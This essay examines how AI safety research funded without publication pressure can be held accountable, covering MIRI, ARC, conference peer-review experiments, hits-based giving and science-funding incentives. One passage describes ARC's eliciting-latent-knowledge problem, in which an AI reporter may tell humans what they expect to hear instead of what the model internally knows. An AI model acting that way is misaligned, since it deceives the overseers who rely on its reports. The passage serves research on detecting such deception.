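# Accountability and drift in AI safety research funded without publication pressure

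## Research without publication pressure, and the feedback it lacks

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people want and to keep them from causing serious harm. Much of it is published at conferences and in journals, like other computer science. But philanthropic funders and mission-driven organisations also pay a small number of researchers to spend years on hard, often theoretical problems without requiring a steady supply of papers. This gives the researchers time to think, but it also leaves them and their funders without the usual signs of whether a line of work is going well.

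The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit outside mainstream academia, is a long-running example. It started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spent its early years mostly on explaining the dangers of advanced AI, and turned to technical research in 2013. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest early funder of this research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 general-support grant, which MIRI could spend as it saw fit.

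The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, is another nonprofit of this kind. Some researchers have no employer and live on small grants, which often last a year or less. A few teams inside AI companies also work on long-term safety questions, but they answer to a manager instead of a funder.

These people are free to publish, and many do. But of the five recent results MIRI put forward in 2016 for Open Philanthropy to assess, only one had appeared in conference proceedings. Two were preprints, one was an unfinished draft, and nobody had yet written up the other.

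### Two of the problems

MIRI's main subject in those years was agent foundations, mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason and decide. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. The part that Open Philanthropy's reviewers looked at is also called highly reliable agent design. Textbook models of a rational agent assume, among other things, that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real system does.

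Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it or found an exception. Standard probability theory is little help in deciding how likely it is to be true, because it requires certainty about logic. If a statement φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, then P(φ) = 1, and if the axioms refute it, then P(φ) = 0. So if a proof of Goldbach's conjecture exists, its probability must be 1, even for someone who doesn't know the proof. Mathematicians nevertheless hold graded opinions about open conjectures, and some of those opinions are more sensible than others. The problem of saying which ones, and why, is called logical uncertainty. It interests MIRI because any real AI system will run out of computing time long before it works out everything its beliefs imply.

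ARC's problem sounds more like engineering. Its December 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, concerns an AI model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Suppose a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a burglar takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The model correctly predicts a picture of a diamond. To do so, it may have had to represent the burglary in its internal calculations, and in that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, but the predicted picture doesn't show the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows rather than what a human would expect to hear.

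One could train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions about the vault, and reward it whenever its answers match those of human labellers. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains for lay readers why this is not enough. Two very different reporters would do well in such training. A "direct translator" reads the model's internal state and puts it into human terms, while a "human simulator" ignores that state and works out what a person looking at the screen would believe. The two give identical answers on the training examples if the labellers make no mistakes, but any mistake gives the simulator a higher score because it copies the mistake. ARC wanted a training method that would produce the translator even in the worst case. When it invited outside proposals in the contest *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it could still describe a way for every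 strategy it had thought of to fail.

A good year's work on either problem is hard to define, because there is no product to test and a researcher might reasonably spend the year discovering that an approach fails.

### What peer review and citation supply

Researchers in most sciences get part of their feedback from peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other specialists to judge a paper before accepting it, and part from citations in later papers. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Review filters papers imperfectly. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked more than 4,000 of the accepted papers and claimed to have found invented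 citations in at least 53 of them, Fortune (2026) reported. Each of those papers had at least three reviewers.

Review also corrects mistakes, before and after publication. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls on machine-learning conferences to open a track for refutations, lists prominent work that other researchers have publicly contested. One example is a paper that won an Outstanding Paper award at the ICML conference in 2022 and claimed that a way of condensing training data protects privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no better privacy than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof made the theory meaningless. The award committee had missed this, but other researchers could challenge the claim because it was published and precise.

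Conference schedules also impose deadlines. NeurIPS (2026) set its review period to begin on 29 May 2026 and its decisions for 24 September, so anyone who wants a place at the conference has to finish something by spring, however incomplete the larger project.

Conference publication leaves a public record of names, dates and claims. Safety research outside the conferences is scattered across preprints, forum posts and grant pages. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a structured list of some 800 links, compiled by going through a year of alignment preprints and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. Its compilers say they are specialists in almost none of the work and spent about two hours on each entry.

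### How noisy the baseline is

Unpublished research should be compared with peer review as conferences actually practice it, since none of them meets the ideal. NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewing by sending the same papers to two committees.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, describe the earlier test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly chose 170 submissions, about a tenth of the total, and randomly split the reviewers into two groups, each of which judged all 170 papers independently. They divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. New chairs repeated the test in 2021 with five times as many papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). This time the reviewers did not know that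 a second copy of the paper existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

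The committees did about a third better than chance, and a rerun with different reviewers would have replaced roughly half of the accepted papers. They agreed even less on the top papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

Some of this disagreement is less alarming than it looks. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. If these cases count as agreement, the 2021 figure falls from 23% to 16%. Some authors also put more effort into their replies to the more favorable set of reviews, which may have pushed the two decisions apart. The 2014 sample was small, and *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 19% to 33% for that year's disagreement rate. These two experiments remain the only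 direct measurements. Huang's own estimate, from public ICLR review scores between 2017 and 2025, shows no robust trend in either direction.

Cortes and Lawrence then examined why reviewers disagreed. They modelled each score as y = f + b + ε, where f is the part of a paper's score that all reviewers share, b is how generous a given reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. With b removed, f and ε had almost the same variance (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from individual reviewers' opinions.

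Seven years later they checked the scores against citations. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. The narrow range of scores among accepted papers probably accounts for part of that difference, but one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They also warned that two committees can agree and both be wrong, for example if both accepted papers based on the length of the reference list.

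In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) fitted a simulation to the two experiments, and its results support the same conclusion. In the simulation, papers from the top 3–10% of submissions are accepted 74% of the time, and those from the bottom half only 5% of the time.

A funder can learn little about a group's best work from one acceptance or rejection at NeurIPS. When research never goes to a conference, the greater loss is that nobody rejects the weak papers.

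### Correctness, difficulty, relevance

Reviewers also disagree because a single score combines several judgements. The 2014 NeurIPS instructions described quality, clarity, originality and significance separately, but reviewers then had to give one score from 1 to 10. Safety research needs three separate judgements: correctness (whether a result is right), difficulty (whether it was hard to get) and relevance (whether it helps make AI safe).

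Suppose someone proves a theorem about logical uncertainty. A competent mathematician with enough time can check the proof. Judging whether it was hard requires knowing the neighbouring literature well enough to tell a new idea from a routine one. To judge its relevance to AI safety, a reviewer needs a view of how future AI systems will work and how they might fail, and no academic field trains people in that. "Significance" on a conference review form is a separate criterion that mostly concerns whether other researchers will use the idea. Some journals, such as PLOS One, review only for technical soundness and do not judge importance.

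Agent foundations research is most open to doubt about its relevance. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found four arguments for the work. The most modest is that it is useful for understanding some safety problems. Another is that researchers are too confused about agency to align anything until the confusion clears. The two most ambitious require a theory exact enough to build a safe agent from the ground up, or to predict how any agent will behave. A theorem that succeeds by the most modest argument might be nearly worthless by the last. Rice and Manheim add that proponents have not always made clear which argument they rely on, and that none of the academic disciplines the work touches has fully evaluated it. Open Philanthropy treated relevance and progress as separate questions when it reviewed MIRI in 2016.

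ARC's 2021 report on ELK consisted mainly of a problem and a list of failed solutions, so a referee would have found little in it to certify as correct. Its worth depends on whether human simulators will appear in real systems, and ARC said only that they may or may not.

### Accountability and drift

Accountability here means having to show what the work achieved to someone who can act on it. How accountable researchers are depends on whom they answer to, for what, and with what consequences. A conference author answers to three or four reviewers and an area chair for one paper, and if they reject it, another venue may accept it within months. A nonprofit on general support answers for several years' work to a few funders, who can end the grant. Someone who posts on a forum answers to anyone who comments, and the comments may be sharper than any referee's report, but the commenters do not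 control the researcher's funding.

These arrangements can fail separately. A funder may have enough power but be unable to judge the mathematics, while the person best able to judge it has no say over the money.

Drift is a change in a research programme's question, standard of success or mission that no result or stated reason justifies. Good researchers often change direction without drifting, as ARC did after its ELK report. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* changed the question to whether a diamond appears on camera for the same reason as in the training examples or for a different one. ARC explained why it thought an answer would help with the original problem, and conceded that it did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". Readers can dispute ARC's argument, but the change was not drift because ARC gave a reason for it.

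ARC's standard of success would drift if, after asking for a method that works in the worst case, it began, without saying so, to accept methods that usually work. A nonprofit's mission would drift if it raised money to reduce the risks of AI and gradually moved, without any identifiable decision, into making AI systems more capable.

Peer review is a weak defence against drift. Referees see one paper at a time, and a programme can move far from its original question even if each paper is sound. Publication can even cause drift if researchers keep choosing work that referees like. But the published record lets an outsider compare ten years of papers and see where the question changed. If a group publishes little, the outsider has to rely on grant pages, forum posts and the researchers' memories.

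## Hits-based giving: funding research before there is evidence

Unlike conference reviewers, who judge finished papers, funders of long-term safety research have to decide while there is little or nothing to read. In his 2016 essay "Hits-based Giving", Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, explained why it would fund projects despite having little evidence. Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few very large successes make up for them. Karnofsky was writing about philanthropy in general, but the argument fits agent foundations and ELK well, since nobody could have shown in advance that either would work.

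### The argument

The essay starts from expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Karnofsky compares two $1 million grants. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected value is also 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000). He considers the two equally promising. A funder who agrees has no reason to avoid risk as such, and Karnofsky was willing to support work that had a more than 90% chance of failing if the possible gain was large enough.

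The example doesn't favour risky grants, because the risky and safe options do equally well. Karnofsky needs another reason to think that long shots will often do better, and part of his argument is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a biologist and women's rights activist, paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. The scientists could not proceed without a $40,000 check from her, according to *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, an interview with Karnofsky (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). His other example is the donors who spent heavily on the conservative legal movement in the United States when they could not predict whether it would succeed. He chose all of these for the size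 of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

He also argues that philanthropists are unusually well placed to take such risks because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. Two years later, in *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), he put this more bluntly, describing his organisation as free from "accountability to near-term outcomes". He compares philanthropy to venture capital, in which investors back many start-ups and earn most of their return from a handful.

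The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that they may suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody has listed the comparable projects that failed. He counters that each of these donors would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. That limits how many donors one would have to count, but it doesn't tell us how many of their other grants failed.

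The comparison with venture capital is imperfect for a different reason: investors eventually learn which start-ups succeeded from the money they return, but foundations get no such signal. Rockefeller and McCormick had something close to it, because a harvest can be weighed and a pill can be tested in a trial. It is much harder to say what the equivalent would be for a theorem about idealised agents.

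### The rules he drops

Karnofsky rejects any rule of good giving that would systematically discourage the biggest successes, however sensible it is elsewhere. Several familiar rules go.

He does not require strong evidence. Good evidence takes sustained, well-funded work, so other funders have usually explored the causes that already have it. He does not look for a high chance of success either, since a funder would normally need strong evidence to be confident of one. Nor does he defer to experts, because he hopes to give early support to ideas that later overturn expert opinion. He would, however, take it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with him.

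He also gives up on full written justification. He fears that staff who think ahead to the public write-up will avoid grants whose case is complex or hard to summarise. So at Open Philanthropy, staff recommended a grant in an internal document, the decision-makers approved its basic ideas, and then other staff "translated" the document for the public. This probably protects unusual ideas, but it also means that the grant pages outsiders rely on are versions prepared after the decision.

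The most uncomfortable passage concerns bubbles and conflicts of interest. The people whose judgement a funder trusts on an unpopular subject tend to be the few who already share its view, and they are often friends. Karnofsky himself was friends with people who shared his interest in effective giving, and lived with some of them. If he had asked friends not to advise him or seek grants, he would have lost some of the opinions he valued most. He thought that loss was too great when a few projects might account for most of the good the organisation did.

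He acknowledged the danger, and staff were to disclose relevant connections to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, understand the main issues themselves where they could, consider how their relationships might be distorting their view, and consult colleagues without such ties. Most of these protections work only inside the organisation. A later note on the essay says that from August 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer wrote publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations, so outsiders lost one way to check how the protections worked in actual cases.

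### The safeguards he keeps

Karnofsky doesn't think that dropping those rules means funders should back whatever excites them, and he offers some working principles. One is to consider the best and worst plausible cases, meaning how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals and how much damage it would do if it were misguided. The funder uses the worst case to decide how cautious to be and how hard to look for objections.

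Hits-based giving also requires knowing the field deeply, or building a relationship of trust with someone who does. A funder with a superficial view may back a project that others have already turned down for good reasons. Karnofsky also wanted few people making decisions, because he thought a compromise among many is usually defensible but rarely exceptional. In 2016 every grant needed approval only from him and Cari Tuna, one of the donors. Where possible, the money would go to strong leaders with few conditions, which is the reason for general-support grants like the one to MIRI.

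He expected readers to finish a public write-up unsure whether the grant was wise. He promised them the main arguments on both sides, the most important premises, the process, and some idea of how they might investigate for themselves.

Hits-based giving can look like arrogance from outside, and Karnofsky tries to distinguish the two. Arrogant people are certain they are right, jump to conclusions on little information, and in the worst cases deceive or coerce others because they think the goal excuses it. A hits-based funder can put a lot of money into a controversial idea while saying openly that it may be wrong, working hard to understand the case against it, and keeping to ordinary ethics.

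These standards are reasonable, and outsiders can check some of them, but they only describe how a funder should behave while choosing. A careful, candid funder with poor judgement would meet every one of them, and Karnofsky does not say what later evidence would reveal the poor judgement. Grantees can't be relied on to point it out either. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky repeated a joke that a philanthropist never tells a bad joke again, because everybody laughs.

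### What a failed grant can show

Results ought to reveal poor judgement eventually, but that could take many grants. If each grant independently has the same probability p of being a hit, the chance that n grants all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one grant is a hit | Chance that 10 grants all fail | Chance that 29 grants all fail | Number of grants for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
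| 10% | 35% | 5% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 23% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 56% | 149 |

If one funder has a 10% hit rate and another has a 2% hit rate, ten failed grants in a row are about 2.3 times as likely from the worse funder (82% against 35%). An observer who started out thinking she was equally likely to be looking at either funder should now be about 70% sure it is the worse one, which is hardly enough to justify closing it down. If exactly one of the ten grants had been a hit, she should be about 70% sure it is the better one.

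One failed project provides almost no evidence about whether a funder is good, because failure was 90% likely under the good funder and 98% likely under the bad one. So a foundation that funds one theory group for several years without a breakthrough has learned very little about whether the grant was a mistake. Further grants to the same group don't provide the independent evidence that the formula assumes, because every grant for agent foundations will fail if the field turns out to be irrelevant to real AI systems.

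The size of a funder's hits matters as much as its hit rate. A funder with a 2% hit rate does as well as one with a 10% rate if its hits are five times as large.

These limits weaken as the number of grants grows. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in technical AI safety giving for 2025, across more than 200 grants. Among 200 independent grants, a funder with a 10% hit rate would have about 20 hits and one with a 2% rate about 4, and chance would seldom hide that difference. At this size the harder problem is telling a hit from a failure. If an evaluator spots every hit but also mistakes one failure in twenty for a hit, the better funder will appear to have a rate of 14.5% and the worse one 6.9%, so a fivefold difference will look about twofold.

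Predictions about intermediate milestones can be far more informative than final outcomes. Suppose a good research group has an 80% chance of reaching an agreed milestone within a year, and a poor group has a 40% chance. The poor group is three times as likely to miss it (60% against 20%), so one miss gives the funder more evidence about the group's quality than ten failed long shots. But someone has to choose milestones that good groups are more likely to reach.

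### The optimizer's curse

A funder can also go wrong when choosing projects, even if its estimates are right on average. If it estimates the value of many projects and picks the highest, that project is probably at the top partly because it is good and partly because the funder overestimated it. On average, its actual value will therefore fall short of the estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

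*Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration. Three options are all truly worth zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With thirty such options, the highest estimate averages about 2. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value, and this still held after *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results.

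The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but need not make the choice bad. If every estimate is equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. Funders of safety research rarely have equally uncertain estimates. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a forum post, worried about this problem when funders compare causes, since the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash.

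Unequal uncertainty can make a ranking of charities unreliable. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), a pseudonymous essay, shows this with a simulation of 30 charities whose true effects are drawn from the same distribution, with an average of 0 lives saved and a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50 for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. Over ten thousand runs, an evaluator who picks the highest estimate chooses a speculative charity 93% of the time, and usually wrongly. Choosing only among the grounded charities saves nearly twice as many lives.

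Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate V towards a prior guess μ, the value one would expect before looking at the project:

adjusted estimate = αV + (1 − α)μ, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

Here σ_error is the spread of the evaluator's errors and σ_true is the spread of the projects' real values. In the simulation, α is 0.8 for grounded charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. With μ = 0, a grounded charity with an estimate of 250 lives and a speculative one with an estimate of 1,000 both have an adjusted estimate of 200 lives.

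None of this refutes Karnofsky, because the simulation assumes that speculative projects vary no more in real value than grounded ones, and the case for hits-based giving is that they vary more. If the true values of the speculative projects had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, α would be 0.8 for them too, and they would need no extra discount. The curse also weakens if there is a long tail of enormous real successes, and strengthens if there is a long tail of enormous errors. The disagreement is therefore about how much speculative projects really differ in value, and funders see only their own estimates, which mix real differences with mistakes.

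A funder can at least try to shrink the errors. Karnofsky's insistence on deep knowledge of a field does that if the knowledge is real. His use of the best plausible case as a rough measure of importance seems more vulnerable to error, since a funder who ranks projects this way will favour those whose best case it has most exaggerated. Replacing the numbers with gut feeling doesn't solve the problem, because a gut feeling can be wrong by more. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, can discount a shaky result directly. It multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence rests almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment. A funder can't do this for research on logical uncertainty, which offers no experiment to discount.

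### Attempts to count the hits

Some people have tried to replace these hypothetical hit rates with real ones. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford worried that with poor selection the approach might amount to giving at random, and offered $1,500 to anyone who could find out. In March 2017 he set out a more careful plan and raised the payment to $2,000. A volunteer would score twenty large foreign-aid funders from 1975 to 2000 by how hits-based they were, then pick the five highest and five lowest. Hurford and a colleague would rank 40 grants from those ten funders without knowing who had made them. He had given up by August because most large foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

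The results of recent grants are only slightly easier to count. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 grants, worth $803,650, from a fund whose small, speculative grants include AI safety work. He searched briefly online for each grantee's results at least two years after the grant. He judged 6 grants more successful than expected, 5 as successful as expected, 3 less successful than hoped and 3 unsuccessful. He found very little information about the other 6, which had received 36% of the money.

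Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, but in his own table 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. That figure would rise to 74% if the six obscure grants all went well. When he followed up on some grants, he found that a few grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of public work did not always mean a grant had failed. He left out 5 other grants because of a perceived conflict of interest.

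Sempere's "success" is a much lower bar than Karnofsky's "hit". One success was a community centre in Moscow that survived and became financially independent. Sempere found the overall success rate disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. He kept his judgements of individual grants private, partly to spare researchers whose risky projects had failed. The fund has since grown too large for one person to check this way. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and 52 grantees asked that their grants not be publicly reported.

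Open Philanthropy at first expected to review each grant in depth and publish the results, but it had dropped that plan by March 2018. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that most grants were long shots, so staff learned little from tracking each one closely, and that a focus on grantee "accountability" brought limited benefit. Staff would instead hold informal calls with grantees about every six months and note new developments, lessons about how to give, and major milestones that had probably done some good. Clear successes and clear failures had both been rare.

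Davis is right about single grants, as the arithmetic above shows. But a funder can calculate its hit rate only if it records the result of each grant. It was also hard to tell how much credit the funding deserved for the clearer successes. Over 200 American companies pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens after campaigns funded mainly by $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Davis added that much or all of this may have been inevitable once the first companies had pledged, which happened before the money arrived.

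The funder still describes its record through its successes. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* claimed a "(sometimes modest) role" in some of the year's important developments. When the funder became Coefficient Giving in 2025, it still counted hits-based giving among the concepts essential to its grantmaking, Klemin wrote in its newsletter. In the letter of March 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, admitted that he had struggled for years to state the track record crisply, then listed the biggest wins, including over 100,000 lives saved through global health grants. He gave no number for the grants that failed. In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he argued that the potential upside of reducing global catastrophic risks can outweigh how little a funder learns along the way.

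In AI safety, Berger claims the win of having "jumpstarted the field" from 2015, before most philanthropists took the subject seriously. His main example is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. It received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people in each cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That looks like a hit by any ordinary standard for a training programme, and a funder can measure it by counting the alumni who work in the field. Berger's letter has no comparable figure for whether their research makes AI systems safer.

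## What studies of science funding say about tolerating early failure

A funder that expects most of its grants to fail still has to decide whether to keep funding researchers whose first attempts fail. Researchers will avoid risky projects if one failure ends their funding, but some may stop trying if it continues whatever they do. Economists have modelled this problem in general terms and tested parts of their answer in studies of biomedical scientists.

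### Manso's model

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a funder and a researcher who works for two periods. In each period the researcher can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method whose chance is unknown, or shirk. The funder sees whether each period ended in success or failure, but not what the researcher did. Manso calls using the familiar method in both periods "exploitation". "Exploration" means trying the new method first and returning to the familiar one only if the new one fails.

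Suppose a researcher has two years and a familiar method that succeeds half the time each year. A new method has only a 45% chance at first, but a success would raise the estimate to 70%, and a failure would lower it to about 25%. Using the familiar method for both years produces one success on average. Trying the new method first produces an average of 0.45 successes in the first year. The second year adds 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 from the cases where the new method worked and the researcher kept using it, and 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 from the cases where it failed and the researcher went back to the familiar one. The total is 1.04, so exploring is better over two years, even though it is worse in the first.

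If a funder renews only after a good first year, a researcher who mainly wants to keep the grant will pick the familiar method, which offers a 50% chance of renewal, over a new one that offers 45%.

Forgiving every failure doesn't work either, because people who do nothing also fail. The table shows how likely each two-year record is, assuming a shirker succeeds by luck 20% of the time.

| Record over two years | Familiar method | Exploration | Shirking |
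|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 31.5% | 4% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 13.5% | 16% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 27.5% | 16% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 27.5% | 64% |

Two successes are the best evidence that the researcher explored. Manso's cheapest contract for exploration pays nothing for a success followed by a failure, because that record is nearly twice as likely from the familiar method as from exploration. Suppose a year's work takes the same effort with either method, and the researcher needs 1 unit of pay to make up for it. Manso's formulas then give a payment of about 6.6 units for two successes, about 3.3 for a failure followed by a success, and nothing for a success followed by a failure or for two failures.

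In Manso's model, it can even be optimal to pay a researcher for early failure, if the new method is unpromising enough at first and takes much more effort than the familiar one. By his formulas, though, when exploration raises the expected number of successes, such a payment can be optimal only if the familiar method works more than half the time.

The funder also has to commit in advance. In Manso's model, a series of one-year contracts makes exploration more expensive and sometimes cannot produce it at all. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also pushes people towards the familiar method. Saying that failure is welcome may not be enough. Manso retells the case of a Bank of America team that tested new ideas in 25 branches. The bank set the team a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year, because the team feared losing the bank's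 acceptance if too many failed.

Finally, the researcher needs to know how the first year went to decide whether to keep the new method. In the example, using the new method in both years gives 0.9 successes, and using it once and then switching back regardless of the result gives 0.95. Both are worse than never trying it. In Manso's model, feedback only informs the researcher's next choice and carries no penalty.

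### Tests and a complication

Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, tested the idea in a laboratory with a task that made people choose between exploring new approaches and exploiting known ones. One group received a fixed wage, another a share of all its profits, and a third a share of the profits from the second half only. The third group innovated more and performed better than the other two. The experiment supports the logic of the model, at least for people who can see how well they are doing.

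A funder may also not know which researchers are good. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac et al., 2016) studies contracts for a funder that can observe neither ability nor effort. The most profitable contract typically makes people of low ability stop experimenting while their projects are still worth continuing. This distortion disappears if the funder can observe either ability or effort. So some impatience may result from not knowing how able researchers are, and a funder with better information about them can be more patient.

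### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research, offers something close to Manso's contract. It supports scientists for years at a time without tying the money to a project. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder in the field, mostly gives shorter grants for projects that scientists describe in advance. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists under the two systems.

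"Incentives and Creativity" compares 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. Scientists could not be assigned to funders at random, so the study gives more weight to award winners whose records made them look like probable HHMI choices. It then measures how each group's output changed after the date of appointment.

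HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group would predict, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that were cited less than the scientist's own least-cited work from before the appointment, adjusting for the paper's age. Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign that HHMI had done more than pick rising stars, because scientists who were simply improving should have fewer flops.

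The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem. Total output rose by 39%, so flops made up about the same share of papers as they would have otherwise, while the share in the top 1% rose by roughly 40%. The changes in subject are more persuasive, because HHMI investigators moved towards new lines of work after their appointment.

Selection is the main weakness of the design. HHMI's panels read the candidates' work and met the finalists, so they may have spotted promise that didn't show up in publication counts, and weighting by past records can't correct for that. HHMI also gives its investigators more money and prestige, so the comparison doesn't show whether patience, money or prestige produced the extra papers. A famous affiliation may also attract citations by itself. The study is good evidence that the whole package works for very strong biologists, but not that a longer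 grant alone would.

### Long grants with a hard review

HHMI is patient with investigators between reviews but strict when it reviews them. Its appointments lasted five years at the time of the study. They now last seven, and HHMI will renew them for as long as the investigator keeps passing review.

Bodo Stern, who worked at HHMI, described how it reviews its investigators in a talk, *How HHMI Evaluates Science* (Stern, 2019). Investigators submit a research report and the five papers they consider most significant, with a short statement of each paper's impact. The papers come from the latest five to seven years, according to *Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI)*, a profile by DORA, a group that campaigns against judging scientists by journal names. Investigators then present their past work and future plans and take questions from expert advisers, but HHMI's leadership makes the decision.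 HHMI does not consider the number of papers, the journals they appeared in or the amount of grant money the scientist has raised. It also evaluates its reviewers.

This kind of review is a good test of long-term work because a scientist can spend years on failed work and still pass if something good comes out by the end. Someone with thirty mediocre papers gets no credit for the number. The reviewers are specialists. HHMI lists 35 scientists on its review board, chosen to cover the breadth of biomedical research.

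Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, an investigator who fails a review normally keeps their full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two more years, and is meant to use that time to find other support. Those who have already passed two reviews can ask to skip the next one and take a final period of up to five years, but they can't change their minds afterwards.

HHMI has gone further than most funders in separating its reviews from journals. Since January 2026 it has required its laboratories to post their main research articles as free preprints. Staff hope to show that publishing in journals is not necessary. Before the rule, about 50% of HHMI articles appeared first as preprints, compared with 13% in the life sciences generally, according to SPARC's *Impact Stories*. But HHMI's scientists still have to write up their work, and one without five public papers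 has little to show the advisers.

### The ARPA model

The US Defense Department funds high-risk research very differently, through the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which it founded in 1958 and which is now called DARPA. Congress later copied the model for energy research as ARPA-E. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) identifies two essential features of the model: unusual administrative freedom for the agency, and programme directors with the authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively.

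An ARPA programme director usually comes from industry or a university, stays for a few years and has a particular technical goal. Teams agree on milestones and report against them. The director can change the plan, move money to a more promising team or stop a project partway through. HHMI funds researchers and leaves them alone for years, while an ARPA director funds work towards a goal and may drop people who aren't helping to reach it.

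Manso's model helps to explain how both could work. His funder has to rely on results because it can't see what the researcher is doing. If it gets even a rough signal of the researcher's actions, he adds, it should use that too, and rely on it more as it becomes more accurate. A good programme director supplies such a signal, because she can tell a sensible experiment that failed from a year of idleness and treat them differently. But this depends on her technical judgement, and a director who misjudges the field can steer many teams in the wrong direction at once.

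The evidence for the model is weaker than its reputation suggests. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 clean-energy start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. The start-ups patented more than every comparison group, including rejected applicants. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups. The sample is small, and patents are a poor guide to theoretical work.

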